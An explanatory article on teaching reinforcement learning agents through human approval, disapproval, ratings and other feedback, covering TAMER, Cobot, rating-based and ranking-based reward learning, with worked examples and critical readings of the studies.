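# Training Reinforcement Learners with Human Approval and Disapproval

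## Teaching a machine by approval and disapproval

A person can teach a computer program a task by watching it act and signalling approval or disapproval. The program turns each signal into a number and uses the numbers to learn which actions the person approves of. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the good or bad results of its actions. The person is called the *trainer*, the program (or the robot it controls) is the *agent*, and the approval or disapproval is *evaluative feedback*.

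In one experiment at the University of Texas at Austin, the trainer watched a computer play Tetris. In this game, shapes made of four blocks fall one at a time into a grid, a row disappears once blocks fill it, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. The trainer could not move the shapes. While each piece fell, the trainer could press "p" to approve of where the previous piece had landed, press "n" to disapprove, or press nothing. Pressing several times made the signal stronger.

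In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had nine people train an agent this way. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. The trainers practiced first, then did a real session of about fifteen minutes, and the best trainer won a choice of Russian vodka or a dinner. Nobody told them how the agent learned, but they were advised to disapprove of anything connected with a habit they disliked. If the agent never did what they wanted, they were to disapprove more often until it did, then reward it heavily.

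In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the situation the agent faces. In Tetris, this is the pattern of filled cells on a board ten cells wide and twenty high, plus the falling piece. A formula in *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) puts the number of states above 2²⁰⁰, so no agent can learn separately what to do in each one. An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent. The Tetris agent picks a piece's final resting place from a list of the legal ones, so a single action is a whole placement rather than one of the nudges or rotations a human player makes. Placements come less than once a second, so the trainer has time to judge each one. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

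*Reward* is a number that scores what has just happened. Ordinarily a programmer writes a reward function, R, which gives the agent its number after every action; in Tetris that could be the count of rows the placement cleared. The agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of all the reward still to come, with later reward counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present action, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose one placement clears nothing now but lets the agent clear four rows at once three placements later, while another clears a single row now and earns nothing later. With γ at 0.9, the first is worth 0.9³ × 4, or about 2.9, and the second is worth 1. With γ at 0.5, the first is worth only 0.5. With γ at 0, only r₁ counts, so the agent takes the single row.

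The *action value* is the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on. It is an expectation because the game draws each new piece at random from seven shapes. An agent that knew the action values of the best possible policy would not need to plan, because it could take the action with the highest value.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a discount factor, starting states and a reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Knox and Stone removed the reward function, so their Tetris agent received no reward for clearing rows and learned only from the numbers produced by the two keys. They write this as MDP\R, an MDP without its R, a notation they took from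 Abbeel and Ng. The experimenters still counted cleared rows to score the agents, and they told the trainers to aim for a high count, but the agents never received the count.

Tetris has a usable reward function, which the experimenters chose to remove, but many tasks do not have one. Knox and Stone give the example of driving. The agent should stay on the road, avoid obstacles and go fast, and somebody would have to decide in advance how to weigh these goals against each other. An agent that serves a particular person also has to suit that person's preferences, which no programmer knows beforehand.

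The other motive was to reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to learn a task. An agent that starts from nothing may need anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, and a robotic car cannot attempt a mountain road a thousand times. Faster computers do not help much, because a robot that acts ten times a second still needs about seventeen minutes to collect ten thousand samples of experience. A person who already understands the task might spare the agent most of these attempts.

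### Showing, telling and judging

*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) draws on the research of the time to distinguish three ways a person can pass on knowledge to an agent: showing it what to do, telling it what to do, and evaluating what it does.

A *demonstration* is an example of the task that the trainer performs, usually by controlling the agent. The agent records pairs of states and actions and learns to produce similar actions in similar states. One of the best-known cases is ALVINN, a self-driving car from 1989. A person drove while the system recorded camera images and the position of the steering wheel, and a neural network then learned to predict the wheel's position from the images. Other methods infer a reward function that would explain the demonstration, and then train the agent on it. With either approach, the examples cover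 only a small part of the situations that can arise, and the agent has to generalise to the rest. Demonstration isn't possible for some tasks. A robot may have more joints than any simple set of controls can handle, and flying even a simulated helicopter takes an expert.

Advice takes the form of a rule, "when this condition holds, take that action", and can carry a great deal of information in one sentence. In 2009, however, most systems needed the advice in a scripting or programming language, and the ones that accepted English did so only in narrow subjects and after much labelling by hand. That obstacle was specific to the period, but a trainer may still see that the agent has played badly and be unable to say what it should have done.

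A trainer can still help in that case by evaluating, since she only has to watch, judge and send a signal. But each signal gives the agent less information than a demonstration would. A demonstrated Tetris placement identifies one good choice among as many as a few dozen legal ones, while a press of "n" indicates only that the placement the agent tried was poor. Any argument that evaluating is the better way to teach therefore has to show that it is easier for the person, or possible where the alternatives are not.

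### From clickers to a chat room

The idea comes from animal training. In the psychology of learning, *shaping* (the term goes back to B. F. Skinner) means rewarding successively better approximations of the behaviour that the trainer wants. Knox, Fasel and Stone give the example of teaching a dog to jump and touch a coloured circle on a wall. At first the owner rewards the dog for going near the wall; once it does that reliably she saves the larger rewards for touching the wall, and later for touching it higher up. Clicker training is a version in which the trainer first pairs a clicking sound with a reward, until the click itself works as one. In the strict sense it has no signal for disapproval. (Reinforcement learning researchers often use "shaping" more narrowly, for adding an extra reward to the one the environment already provides.)

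Researchers who tried clicker training on machines mostly taught tricks to robot or simulated dogs. Knox and colleagues describe two projects from 2002. Kaplan and colleagues trained a robot dog this way, and Blumberg and colleagues trained a simulated one, which learned sequences of actions and linked them to spoken cues. Both projects were meant as entertainment, and neither team scored its dog against an explicit measure of performance, so it is hard to say how well the training worked or whether it would carry over to a harder task.

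The chat-room agent Cobot is much better documented. It operated in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world dating from 1990, mostly in a busy public room called the Living Room. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues gave it nine actions, including starting a topic of conversation, introducing two users to each other, remarking on the mood of the room, and keeping quiet. Every few minutes it chose one. Any user could respond by typing "reward" or "punish", and Cobot also counted some gestures that users already made to each other, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker versions of the same signals. It learned a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of those present, so that one very active user could not determine its behaviour for everyone.

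From May to October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 such actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 responded 20 times or fewer and 15 responded 50 times or more. User M alone responded 594 times. She liked "roll calls", a word game in which users chime in to agree with a slogan, and Cobot learned to choose them for her with probability 0.99. For most users, the policy stayed close to random, which is about what one would expect from so few responses each.

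Cobot's average reward fell, which is odd because a rising average is the clearest sign of success in ordinary reinforcement learning. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, offer two explanations. Users' tastes may have changed, since the regulars valued novelty and a trick that once amused them could irritate them a few months later. Users may also have stopped responding once they had what they wanted, because giving feedback takes effort and a user who finds Cobot behaving properly has no reason to keep typing "reward".

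Their evidence for the second explanation comes from two committed trainers, User M and User S. Cobot demonstrably adjusted to both, and both gave it less feedback over the months. Two trainers are a small sample, and a satisfied trainer looks the same in the log as one who has lost interest. Under either explanation, though, average reward is a poor measure of the agent's performance. Most of the Tetris trainers had also stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, but they gave a third reason, which was that they did not think they could get the agent to play any better.

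### What its proponents expected

The argument for having trainers evaluate an agent rather than demonstrate the task rests mostly on the trainer's convenience, and its first versions relied on intuition. Knox and Stone wrote in 2008 that their method, TAMER, in which the agent predicts what the trainer will approve of and does that, demands little task expertise and places a "relatively small cognitive load" on the trainer. Cognitive load is the share of a person's working memory that a task takes up. They reasoned that judging a performance takes less thought than giving one, which they called an intuitive assertion. The following year, Knox, Fasel and Stone more cautiously described the load of evaluating as "arguably less" than that of controlling an agent remotely.

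Knox, Taylor and Stone gave the fullest statement in their 2011 paper, *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, where they listed what they expected of both methods before comparing them.

| Expected advantage | Method | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The interface can stay the same across tasks | Feedback | Controls for demonstrating have to fit the task, and some agents, such as a many-jointed robot arm, may be too complex to control at all |
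| It may need less task expertise | Feedback | A person can judge what an action led to without knowing which action was best |
| It likely imposes a lower cognitive load | Feedback | None beyond the statement itself |
| The trainer sees the learned policy | Feedback | The agent acts on what it has learned while training goes on, so its weaknesses show; most demonstration systems hide them |
| Learning is generally better | Demonstration | The trainer supplies the action, instead of a verdict on the one the agent chose |
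| The first few episodes go better | Demonstration | A person is in control, not an untrained agent |
| The controls are often familiar | Demonstration | People know them from video games |

The two entries about interfaces are compatible. A fixed pair of keys helps the system's builder and a trainer who moves between tasks, while familiar controls help a first-time trainer. Most of the other entries also apply to different circumstances, so Knox and colleagues concluded that neither method would be best in every case. They expected the result to depend on how well the trainer had mastered the interface, how much she knew about the task, how much attention she could give it, and how much harm early mistakes would do.

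They called all seven entries hypotheses and warned on the same page that their pilot study with sixteen students had not supported every one. Some later descriptions keep these hedges. MIT Media Lab's project page *Robot Learning from Human-Generated Rewards* presents the method as a way for "technically unskilled end-users" to teach robots, and says only that, compared with demonstration, feedback "may require less task expertise and place less cognitive load".

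That page mentions both programming expertise, which is knowing how to write code or how learning algorithms work, and task expertise, which is knowing about whatever the agent is supposed to learn, such as Tetris or helicopters. In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone wanted methods that anyone who knew the task could use, even if they couldn't program. They tested this on Tetris and on Mountain Car, a simulation in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. In each task, at least a quarter of the trainers could not program. This is decent evidence that feedback works without programming expertise, but it does not favour feedback over demonstration, because demonstrating a task, for example by steering the simulated car with three keys, takes no programming either.

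The same experiments provide much less evidence about task expertise, because the trainers knew the task. They knew how the experimenters would score the agent, and those in the Mountain Car experiment were also told to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of what a nearly perfect run looked like.

There is also some tension between the claim and the method it is meant to support. A TAMER agent considers only the approval it expects for its next action. Knox and Stone justify this by assuming that the trainer has already taken the action's long-term effects into account. In Tetris, a piece that covers an empty cell does no immediate harm but blocks the row beneath it for a long time, and a trainer who has not learned to worry about holes may well approve of it. Helicopters, which Knox and Stone cite as something people could judge but not fly, raise the same difficulty.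 Anyone can see a crash, but disapproving of the control movement that will cause it a few seconds later requires knowing where that movement leads.

So the claim about expertise is most plausible when an action's consequences appear before the trainer has to respond. Knox and colleagues made a related point in 2011, that giving feedback may require more knowledge of which courses of events are good and less of what each action will do.

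## What the trainer presses, and how it becomes a number

One advantage Knox and colleagues expected of feedback is that the interface can stay the same whatever actions the agent can take. A demonstration has to specify an action, so the controls must offer a way to produce every action available to the agent. With feedback, the program already knows which action the agent took, because the program chose it, so the trainer only has to add "good" or "bad".

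### One pair of keys for every task

A trainer can use the same two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval, to teach an agent to play Tetris, balance a pole on a moving cart, or move a robot arm. To demonstrate the tasks instead, a person would need different controls for each one. For Tetris, she needs keys that shift and rotate the piece. To balance the pole, she needs to push the cart left or right, fast enough to catch the pole before it falls. For the robot arm, she needs some control over every joint, or over the position and angle of the hand.

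The video game Super Mario is in between. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) let museum visitors train an agent in a version of the game where the character can go left, go right or do neither, jump or not, and sprint or not. This gives twelve combinations at every step. The trainers needed only two keys, whereas a player needs several buttons and some skill at pressing them together.

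Demonstrating with a robot arm is harder, though a good controller helps a lot. For *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) recruited 40 people in the lobby of a university building, none of them familiar with robots. Each used an Xbox controller to steer an arm with six joints, fetch a jar of topping and pour some on an ice cream. They had at most three minutes of practice and one attempt, and 34 succeeded. So beginners can sometimes give demonstrations through a body-specific interface, at least for one arm and one short task. But someone had to map the controller's sticks and buttons to that particular arm, and would have to do it again for a robot with legs.

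However, the keys are the only part of a feedback system that stays the same across tasks. Li and colleagues still had to choose which features of the surroundings their agent should detect, such as pits, enemies, coins and the distance to each, and an agent for Tetris needs different features.

The simple interface limits how much information the trainer can convey with each press. Engineers measure information in *bits*. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely actions takes three such questions, since each answer halves the number left, so demonstrating one of the eight conveys up to 3 bits. In general, naming one of *n* actions conveys up to log₂ *n* bits, or about 3.6 bits for Mario's twelve actions. A yes or no conveys at most 1 bit, however many actions there are.

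It usually conveys less than that. Suppose that exactly one of the eight actions is right and that an untrained agent tries one at random. Approval settles the matter and is worth the full 3 bits, but it comes only one time in eight. Disapproval leaves seven candidates, which is worth log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. The average is about 0.54. Early in training, then, most of what the trainer has to say is "no", and each "no" rules out very little. (If several of the actions would do, both methods have less to convey.)

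### From the press to the number

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the conversion as a function with two outputs. It takes a raw measurement, such as a key press, and returns a target, meaning the piece of behaviour that the person was judging, and a value, meaning the number to attach to it:

φ(measurement) = (target, value)

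Key presses are easy to turn into numbers. Li and colleagues counted each press of one key as +1 and each press of the other as −1. It is harder to work out which action a press refers to, because the trainer presses the key some time after the action that prompted it. The program therefore has to spread the credit over several recent actions.

When every press has the same fixed value, a trainer can still show degrees of approval by pressing repeatedly, as in the Tetris experiment. Li and colleagues added up the credit from all the presses that might refer to the same action. If the program gives an action 0.6 of the credit for each press and the action before it 0.4, three quick approvals of +1 each produce +1.8 for the later action and +1.2 for the earlier one. But nobody tells the trainer how much stronger three presses should be than one, and different trainers may press a different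 number of times to show the same degree of approval.

Some evidence suggests that the strength matters. Li and colleagues trained new agents on the recorded training sessions, once with the original numbers and once with only their signs, so that +1.8 and +0.4 both became a plain positive. Both kinds of agent first learned to run to the right, which finishes the level and earns most of the points. Their scores then dropped when the trainers moved on to harder things, such as picking up mushrooms, which earn no points. Only the agents trained on the original numbers recovered. This shows that reducing the numbers to signs removed useful information, but it doesn't isolate the effect of repeated pressing, because the original numbers also contained the program's estimate of which action each press referred to.

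The trainer also spends much of her time pressing nothing, and the designer has to decide what that means. Counting it as zero, the obvious choice because it is halfway between +1 and −1, can undo what the agent has learned. Suppose a trainer approves of an action ten times and then, satisfied, watches the next ninety repetitions in silence. The average for that action falls to 0.1, while an inferior action that she approved of once, and that the agent never repeated, still averages 1.

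This worry is realistic, since trainers do fall silent. In the Mario study, feedback rose at first and then dropped sharply in every group, as it had with Cobot's two most committed users. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by suspending learning until the next press, but this means the agent ignores any information in the silence. Loftin and colleagues instead wrote an algorithm that interprets silence using an estimate of the trainer's habits. Silence probably means that a trainer who mostly punishes mistakes is content, but that one who mostly praises is not.

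Metz and colleagues add that the meaning of silence depends on how feedback is collected. If a trainer can comment at any time, her silence may mean agreement, and the comments she does make probably mark unusually good or bad moments. Asking her to judge each piece of behaviour removes the need to interpret silence, but her answers no longer show which moments she thought worth mentioning.

### Asking for a verdict or waiting for one

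*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports a virtual reality experiment on whether the person or the system should start the exchange. Participants wore a headset and stood at a sorting station in a simulated workshop. A humanoid robot brought them crates of objects to sort by colour and carried the sorted crates to a conveyor belt, while two more robots moved about in the background. The robots stopped whenever they came within a metre of anyone, so there were no collisions.

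Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down in a pop-up window. One group of 23 could open the window whenever they liked. For the other group of 21, it appeared at every third crate the robot took to the belt. The session lasted up to fifteen minutes. Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires about how safe and how in control they had felt, and how demanding the work had been. The analysis left out four more participants, who had given no feedback.

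The group that the system prompted gave an average of 9.2 verdicts each, against 5.2 in the group that chose its own moments. The extra verdicts did not measurably raise the prompted group's workload or the time they spent on each verdict. Of the prompted group's verdicts, 93% were thumbs-up, against 78% in the other group. A signal that is positive 93% of the time conveys at most about 0.37 bits per press, and one that is positive 78% of the time at most about 0.76. The maximums for a whole session are therefore close, at 3.4 bits for the prompted group and 4.0 for the other.

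The main result is that the thumbs matched the safety questionnaire better when participants chose their own moments to give feedback than when the system prompted them. Among participants who chose their own moments, the odds of a thumbs-up (thumbs-up per thumbs-down) nearly tripled with each unit of the normalised safety score. Among prompted participants, the odds hardly changed, so those who had felt unsafe pressed thumbs-up about as often as those who had felt safe. The estimated difference between the slopes is 1.0 on the log-odds scale (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). The interval excludes zero, but the true difference could be small.

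Coroiu and colleagues suggest that timing explains it. Someone who feels crowded but sees the question a minute later may answer for the last few seconds, which were fine. They also point out two faults in their prompts. The window appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood, and because the robots always stopped in time, the distance was in a sense always "sufficient". The 93% approval rate may also have left too little variation for any questionnaire to match.

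The results on physical danger are weaker. For each verdict, Coroiu and colleagues calculated how close the robot had come to a collision in the previous five seconds. They conclude that people who chose when to give a verdict were more sensitive to near misses than people who were prompted. However, the interval for that difference includes zero, and the coefficients in the appendix appear to show the opposite, with greater threat to the participant associated with slightly fewer thumbs-up in the prompted group and almost no change in the other.

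The experiment measured agreement between two things the same person reported, and no robot was trained on these verdicts. The participants were staff at the researchers' own institute. The results support letting trainers give feedback when they want to, as the Tetris and Mario trainers could, more than they support any claim about how well a robot would learn from that feedback.

### Ratings instead of a yes or no

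A finer scale can get more information out of each response. A five-point rating can convey up to 2.3 bits and a ten-point rating up to 3.3, if people use all the points consistently. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compares binary feedback with ten-point feedback. In their later work on progress, Yu and colleagues conclude from it that scores are noisy and are consistent only when read as approximate. An 8 and a 3 probably differ, but a program should not give much weight to the difference between an 8 and a 7.

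In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a small number of named grades, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The person watches a clip of one or two seconds and grades it as a whole, instead of approving of single actions. They argue against the *pairwise preference*, in which the person watches two clips and picks the better one. A preference conveys at most one bit and does not show how much better the winner was or whether both clips were terrible.

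Their program learns a reward function that gives a number to each state and action. It adds up these numbers over a clip, with the usual discounting, and rescales the totals so that the worst clip in the collection gets 0 and the best gets 1. Call the rescaled total *R*. The program then divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per grade, with boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, B₂ and so on up to 1, and estimates the probability that the person would give the clip grade *i*:

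Q(i) = exp[−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)] ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all grades)

The product (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so the grade whose interval contains R gets the highest probability. The constant k represents how consistent the person is, and a higher k separates the probabilities more sharply.

Suppose there are three grades with boundaries at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, that k is 30, and that the program puts a clip's total at 0.5. The three expressions are e⁻³, e^1.2 and e⁻³, which gives "neutral" a probability of about 97% and the other two about 1.5% each. The *loss*, the number that training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the person gave. It is 0.03 if she said "neutral" and 4.2 if she said "bad", in which case the program changes its reward function to lower the clip's total.

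The program sets the boundaries by how often the person gives each rating. If she called 20 clips out of 100 "bad", it puts the first boundary halfway between its 20th and 21st lowest totals. This lets a strict grader and a lenient one both train the agent without agreeing on what "good" means.

More grades helped only up to a point. One of the researchers trained Cheetah, a simulated running robot, three times with each number of grades from two to eight. Three to seven grades worked better than two or eight. The suggested reason for the drop at eight is that a person can no longer attach a clear meaning to each grade. With simulated graders, which apply grades consistently, more grades improved results on one walking task, but two or three grades worked best on a four-legged robot. One human grader and two simulations are too little evidence to establish a best number of grades for all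 tasks.

White and colleagues also compared ratings with preferences in a study with 20 people who were new to the tasks. Each person used both methods in random order, for thirty minutes each, with a ten-minute break in between. Seven trained Cheetah to run, seven trained a simulated swimmer, and six trained a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. In questionnaires, participants found preferences more demanding and more discouraging, and felt they had done the job better with ratings. They were evenly split on which method they liked more, and one participant chose preferences because they were more of a challenge.

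The ratings in this study had only two grades, "good" and "bad". People found rating one clip this way less demanding than choosing between two clips, but this does not show that a finer scale is easy to use. Each response conveyed at most one bit under either method, so the objection about the single bit applied to both.

Ratings were, however, faster to give than preferences. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute and 8.7 preferences, and on Cheetah, where the two clips often looked alike, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating. This is some support for ratings, the simpler judgement, but each preference involves watching two clips, so people got through slightly more clips per minute when comparing.

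Agents trained with ratings did about as well as those trained with preferences on Cheetah and somewhat better on the swimmer. White and colleagues report a clearer advantage for ratings among the best three trainers in each task, but picking the best three of seven after seeing the results makes that comparison hard to trust. They expect preferences to remain better at distinguishing between clips that would get the same rating, and suggest starting with ratings and refining with preferences.

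### Using only the order of the ratings

White's loss is smallest when every clip of a grade falls near the middle of that grade's interval. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that this pushes the program to treat clips with the same grade as equally good, even though a person who calls two clips "good" has not said that. Their method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), assumes only that every clip with a higher grade is better than every clip with a lower one.

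At each training step, R4 takes one clip from each grade, predicts the total reward of each, and ranks the clips by these predictions, starting from 0 for the lowest. It then compares each clip's rank with the grade the person gave it. Suppose the person rated three clips 1, 2 and 0, where 0 is "bad", 1 is "neutral" and 2 is "good", and the program's predictions put them at ranks 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average of the squared differences:

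[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] ÷ 3 = (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2/3

The program correctly ranks the "good" clip highest but has the other two in the wrong order. To reduce the loss, it has to raise its prediction for the first clip and lower its prediction for the third until their order reverses. The loss is then 0, however far apart the predictions are.

The program learns by making small changes to its reward function and following whichever ones reduce the loss. But a small change usually leaves the predictions in the same order, so a loss based on ordinary ranks stays the same and the program can't tell which changes would help. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which move gradually as the predictions move. For example, predictions of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2, and one setting of the soft version gives 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

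Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no mistakes and the ranking is accurate enough, the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that put the clips in the person's order. When ratings contain mistakes, the method's target is the average rating a clip would receive, so random mistakes do little harm as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. Errors that consistently favour worse behaviour would still distort the learned reward.

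In a test of R4, eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, of a one-legged robot hopping, or of both. Participants chose how many grades to use, could add one below the lowest if they saw a worse clip, and could skip clips they were unsure about. Each ended up with between 4 and 12 grades. From the same ratings, R4 produced better agents than White's method on both tasks. The hopper's average score was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with White's method, and the arm's was −28 and −45 respectively, where closer to zero is better.

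After rating, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was, with answers from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

| Question | Average answer |
| --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 2.29 |
| Physical demand | 1.57 |
| Feeling hurried | 1.71 |
| Effort | 2.29 |
| Insecurity or discouragement | 1.29 |
| Success (higher is better) | 4.86 |
| Overall workload | 2.05 |

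These are low scores, and Kharyal and colleagues take them as further evidence that rating is a feasible way to teach, but the evidence is slight. The questionnaire was added partway through the study, and only the last five of the eight participants filled it in. (The averages are all multiples of one seventh, so some of the five may have filled it in once for each task.) Seven of the eight worked in computing, most of them in machine learning or artificial intelligence. Participants gave only ratings, not preferences, single approvals or demonstrations, so the scores are not evidence that rating is less work than any other method.

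### Progress estimates and facial expressions

The two remaining signals change what the trainer reports. Yu and colleagues asked people to estimate how much of a task a robot had completed, from 0 to 100. They compared these *progress* estimates with ordinary scores, on the same scale, for how well the robot was doing. Ideally, progress depends only on the present situation, not on how the robot got there.

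A study of 36 people shows the difference. They watched videos of a robot making tea, and half estimated its progress while half gave scores, both on a scale from 0 to 100. In one video, the robot dropped the cup at the start but went through the remaining motions. At the end, the average progress estimate was 23, but the average score was 91 because the last few movements looked right. In another video, the robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of setting it down, but finished the job. Progress ended at 89 and the score at 63. People can therefore rate the same video high or low depending on the question, which is a reason to tell trainers exactly what they are grading.

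Progress estimates also varied less from person to person. When the lobby volunteers watched replays of their own ice-cream demonstrations, the average standard deviation was 11.6 for progress estimates and 25.5 for scores. In a separate online study of 40 people, the two kinds of feedback took about the same time to give, and workload ratings on the Task Load Index did not differ significantly, though the statistics were too weak to show that the effort was equal. Yu and colleagues did not train a robot on progress estimates, so they did not test whether the greater consistency improves learning.

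Facial expressions might replace key presses as feedback, which would help once the trainer gets tired. To explore this, the Mario study recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam and kept the data from 498. Cameras filmed them for up to fifteen minutes while they trained their agents with the two keys. Some were told that their expressions would also count as feedback, although only the key presses did. Some could see how their agent ranked against those of the relatives or friends training beside them.

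Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict whether a key press was positive or negative from two seconds of video around it. They tested it on people whose videos it had not seen, where guessing would be right about half the time. The network was right 66% of the time for visitors given neither the instruction nor the ranking, 70% for those given only the instruction, 73% for those given only the ranking, and 78% for those given both. Competition made faces more expressive, and people who thought their expressions counted exaggerated them.

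In the first three groups, new agents that learned from the predicted signs instead of the real ones did only slightly better than agents given random feedback. In the fourth, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the real signs. Even that result depended on the keys, because the network processed only moments when the trainer had pressed one. A system without keys would also have to work out whether an expression is feedback for the agent, since a visitor training next to her family may be smiling at something else.

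## TAMER: learning to predict the trainer's reward

In TAMER (short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), the agent learns to predict the numerical reward that the trainer gives through key presses. It uses a formula, or *model*, to estimate how much human reward each possible action would earn, and takes the action with the highest estimate. When the trainer's response differs from the estimate, the agent adjusts the model.

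Knox and Stone write H(s, a) for the reward the trainer would give for action a in state s, and Ĥ(s, a) for the agent's estimate of it. At every time step, the agent goes through the same loop:

1. Read h, the human reward that has arrived since the last step. If it is zero, go straight to step 4.
2. Subtract the predicted reward from h to get the error.
3. Adjust the model slightly, in the direction that makes the error smaller.
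4. Predict the human reward for every action available in the new state, and take the action with the highest prediction.

Statisticians call this kind of fitting *regression*, a form of supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. Each example is an action in a particular state, and the label is the trainer's response. Knox and Stone therefore said in 2008 that the algorithm itself should not be seen as reinforcement learning, even though the agent faces the same kind of task.

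### One update in Tetris

The Tetris agent describes the board with *features*, which are the heights of the ten columns, the height of the tallest one, the nine differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). Knox and Stone give the total as 22, but these add up to 21. The agent describes a placement by how much each feature changes. To predict the human reward, it multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the results.

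Suppose the agent lays a straight piece flat, with one end resting on the tallest column and the other three blocks hanging over columns that are one cell lower. This makes three holes and raises the tallest column by 1. Ignore the other features, and let the weight for holes be −0.2 and the weight for the tallest column −0.1. The predicted human reward is:

(−0.2 × 3) + (−0.1 × 1) = −0.7

The trainer presses "n" twice, so h is −2 and the error is −2 − (−0.7) = −1.3. Each weight then changes by α × error × the change in its feature. The *step size* α sets how far a single response can move the weights, and Knox and Stone suggest 0.01 or less. At 0.01, the new weights are:

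holes: −0.2 + 0.01 × (−1.3) × 3 = −0.239

tallest column: −0.1 + 0.01 × (−1.3) × 1 = −0.113

The agent now predicts −0.83 for the same placement, still far from −2, but the change is enough to affect its play. Suppose the next piece can either make one hole or raise the tallest column by 2. Before the update, the agent predicted −0.2 for both options and would have picked one at random. Now it predicts −0.239 for the hole and −0.226 for the taller column, so it chooses the taller column.

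With such small steps and so few responses, the predictions may never reach the trainer's actual numbers. They don't have to. The agent will choose the same actions as if it knew H exactly, provided its predictions put the actions available in each state in the right order:

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

A constant step size also helps when trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, because each new response partly overwrites the effect of older ones.

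The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but the trainer's disapproval makes it try others. If she keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted reward eventually falls below that of some alternative, and the agent tries the alternative. Knox and Stone found that this produced enough exploration in both of their tasks, but they note that it fails for good actions the trainer doesn't know about. If she has never thought of a better move, she has no reason to punish the agent for a decent one.

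Knox and colleagues also tried predicting approval from the state alone, and the agent learned nothing appreciable. To teach such an agent, the trainer's responses would have to rank a huge number of states correctly. When the prediction also uses the action, the responses only have to identify the best action in each state.

### Leaving the future to the trainer

A TAMER agent uses a discount factor of 0, on the assumption that the trainer has already weighed each action's long-term effects. In a game like checkers, an ordinary reinforcement learner may receive no reward until the end, and then has to work out which of its moves led to it. A trainer who understands the game can disapprove of a bad move straight away, even if it does no immediate harm.

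The change from ordinary reinforcement learning is small enough to make by hand. Sarsa, a standard algorithm, learns action values from environmental reward with this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q is the estimated action value, r is the environmental reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The part in brackets is the error, in which γQ(s′, a′) is the term for future reward. The *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) explains how to turn such an agent into a TAMER agent. The programmer sets γ to 0, which removes the future term, and replaces r with h. The agent must also skip the update when h is 0 and always take the action with the highest prediction. Many versions of Sarsa pass credit back to earlier actions, and a TAMER agent must not do this.

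All of the foresight now has to come from the trainer. Knox and Stone's experiments are consistent with her having enough of it, but they don't test the assumption, because neither compared a discount factor of 0 with any other. (Knox and Stone (2014) later got agents to learn from human reward with higher discount factors.)

### Which action was the press about?

In Tetris, the pieces fall slowly enough for the program to match each press to one placement. But the agent chooses its next placement before it has processed the response to the last one, so it can repeat a mistake once before the trainer's disapproval takes effect.

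When the agent acts several times a second, as in the Mario study, the program has to spread the credit for a press over recent actions. Knox and Stone assume that each press refers to one of these actions, and give each action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the press referred to it.

The probabilities come from research on reaction times. In a 1984 study by William Hockley, people searched a display for an item and pressed a button to answer. Few responses were very fast, most came soon after that, and some came much later. Knox and colleagues approximated this pattern with a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. They don't say whether 0.28 is the scale or its inverse, the rate, but only the scale makes sense. It gives an average delay of 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 seconds, while a rate of 0.28 would give about seven seconds.

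With 0.28 as the scale, the probability that the delay was shorter than x seconds is:

F(x) = 1 − (1 + x/0.28) e^(−x/0.28)

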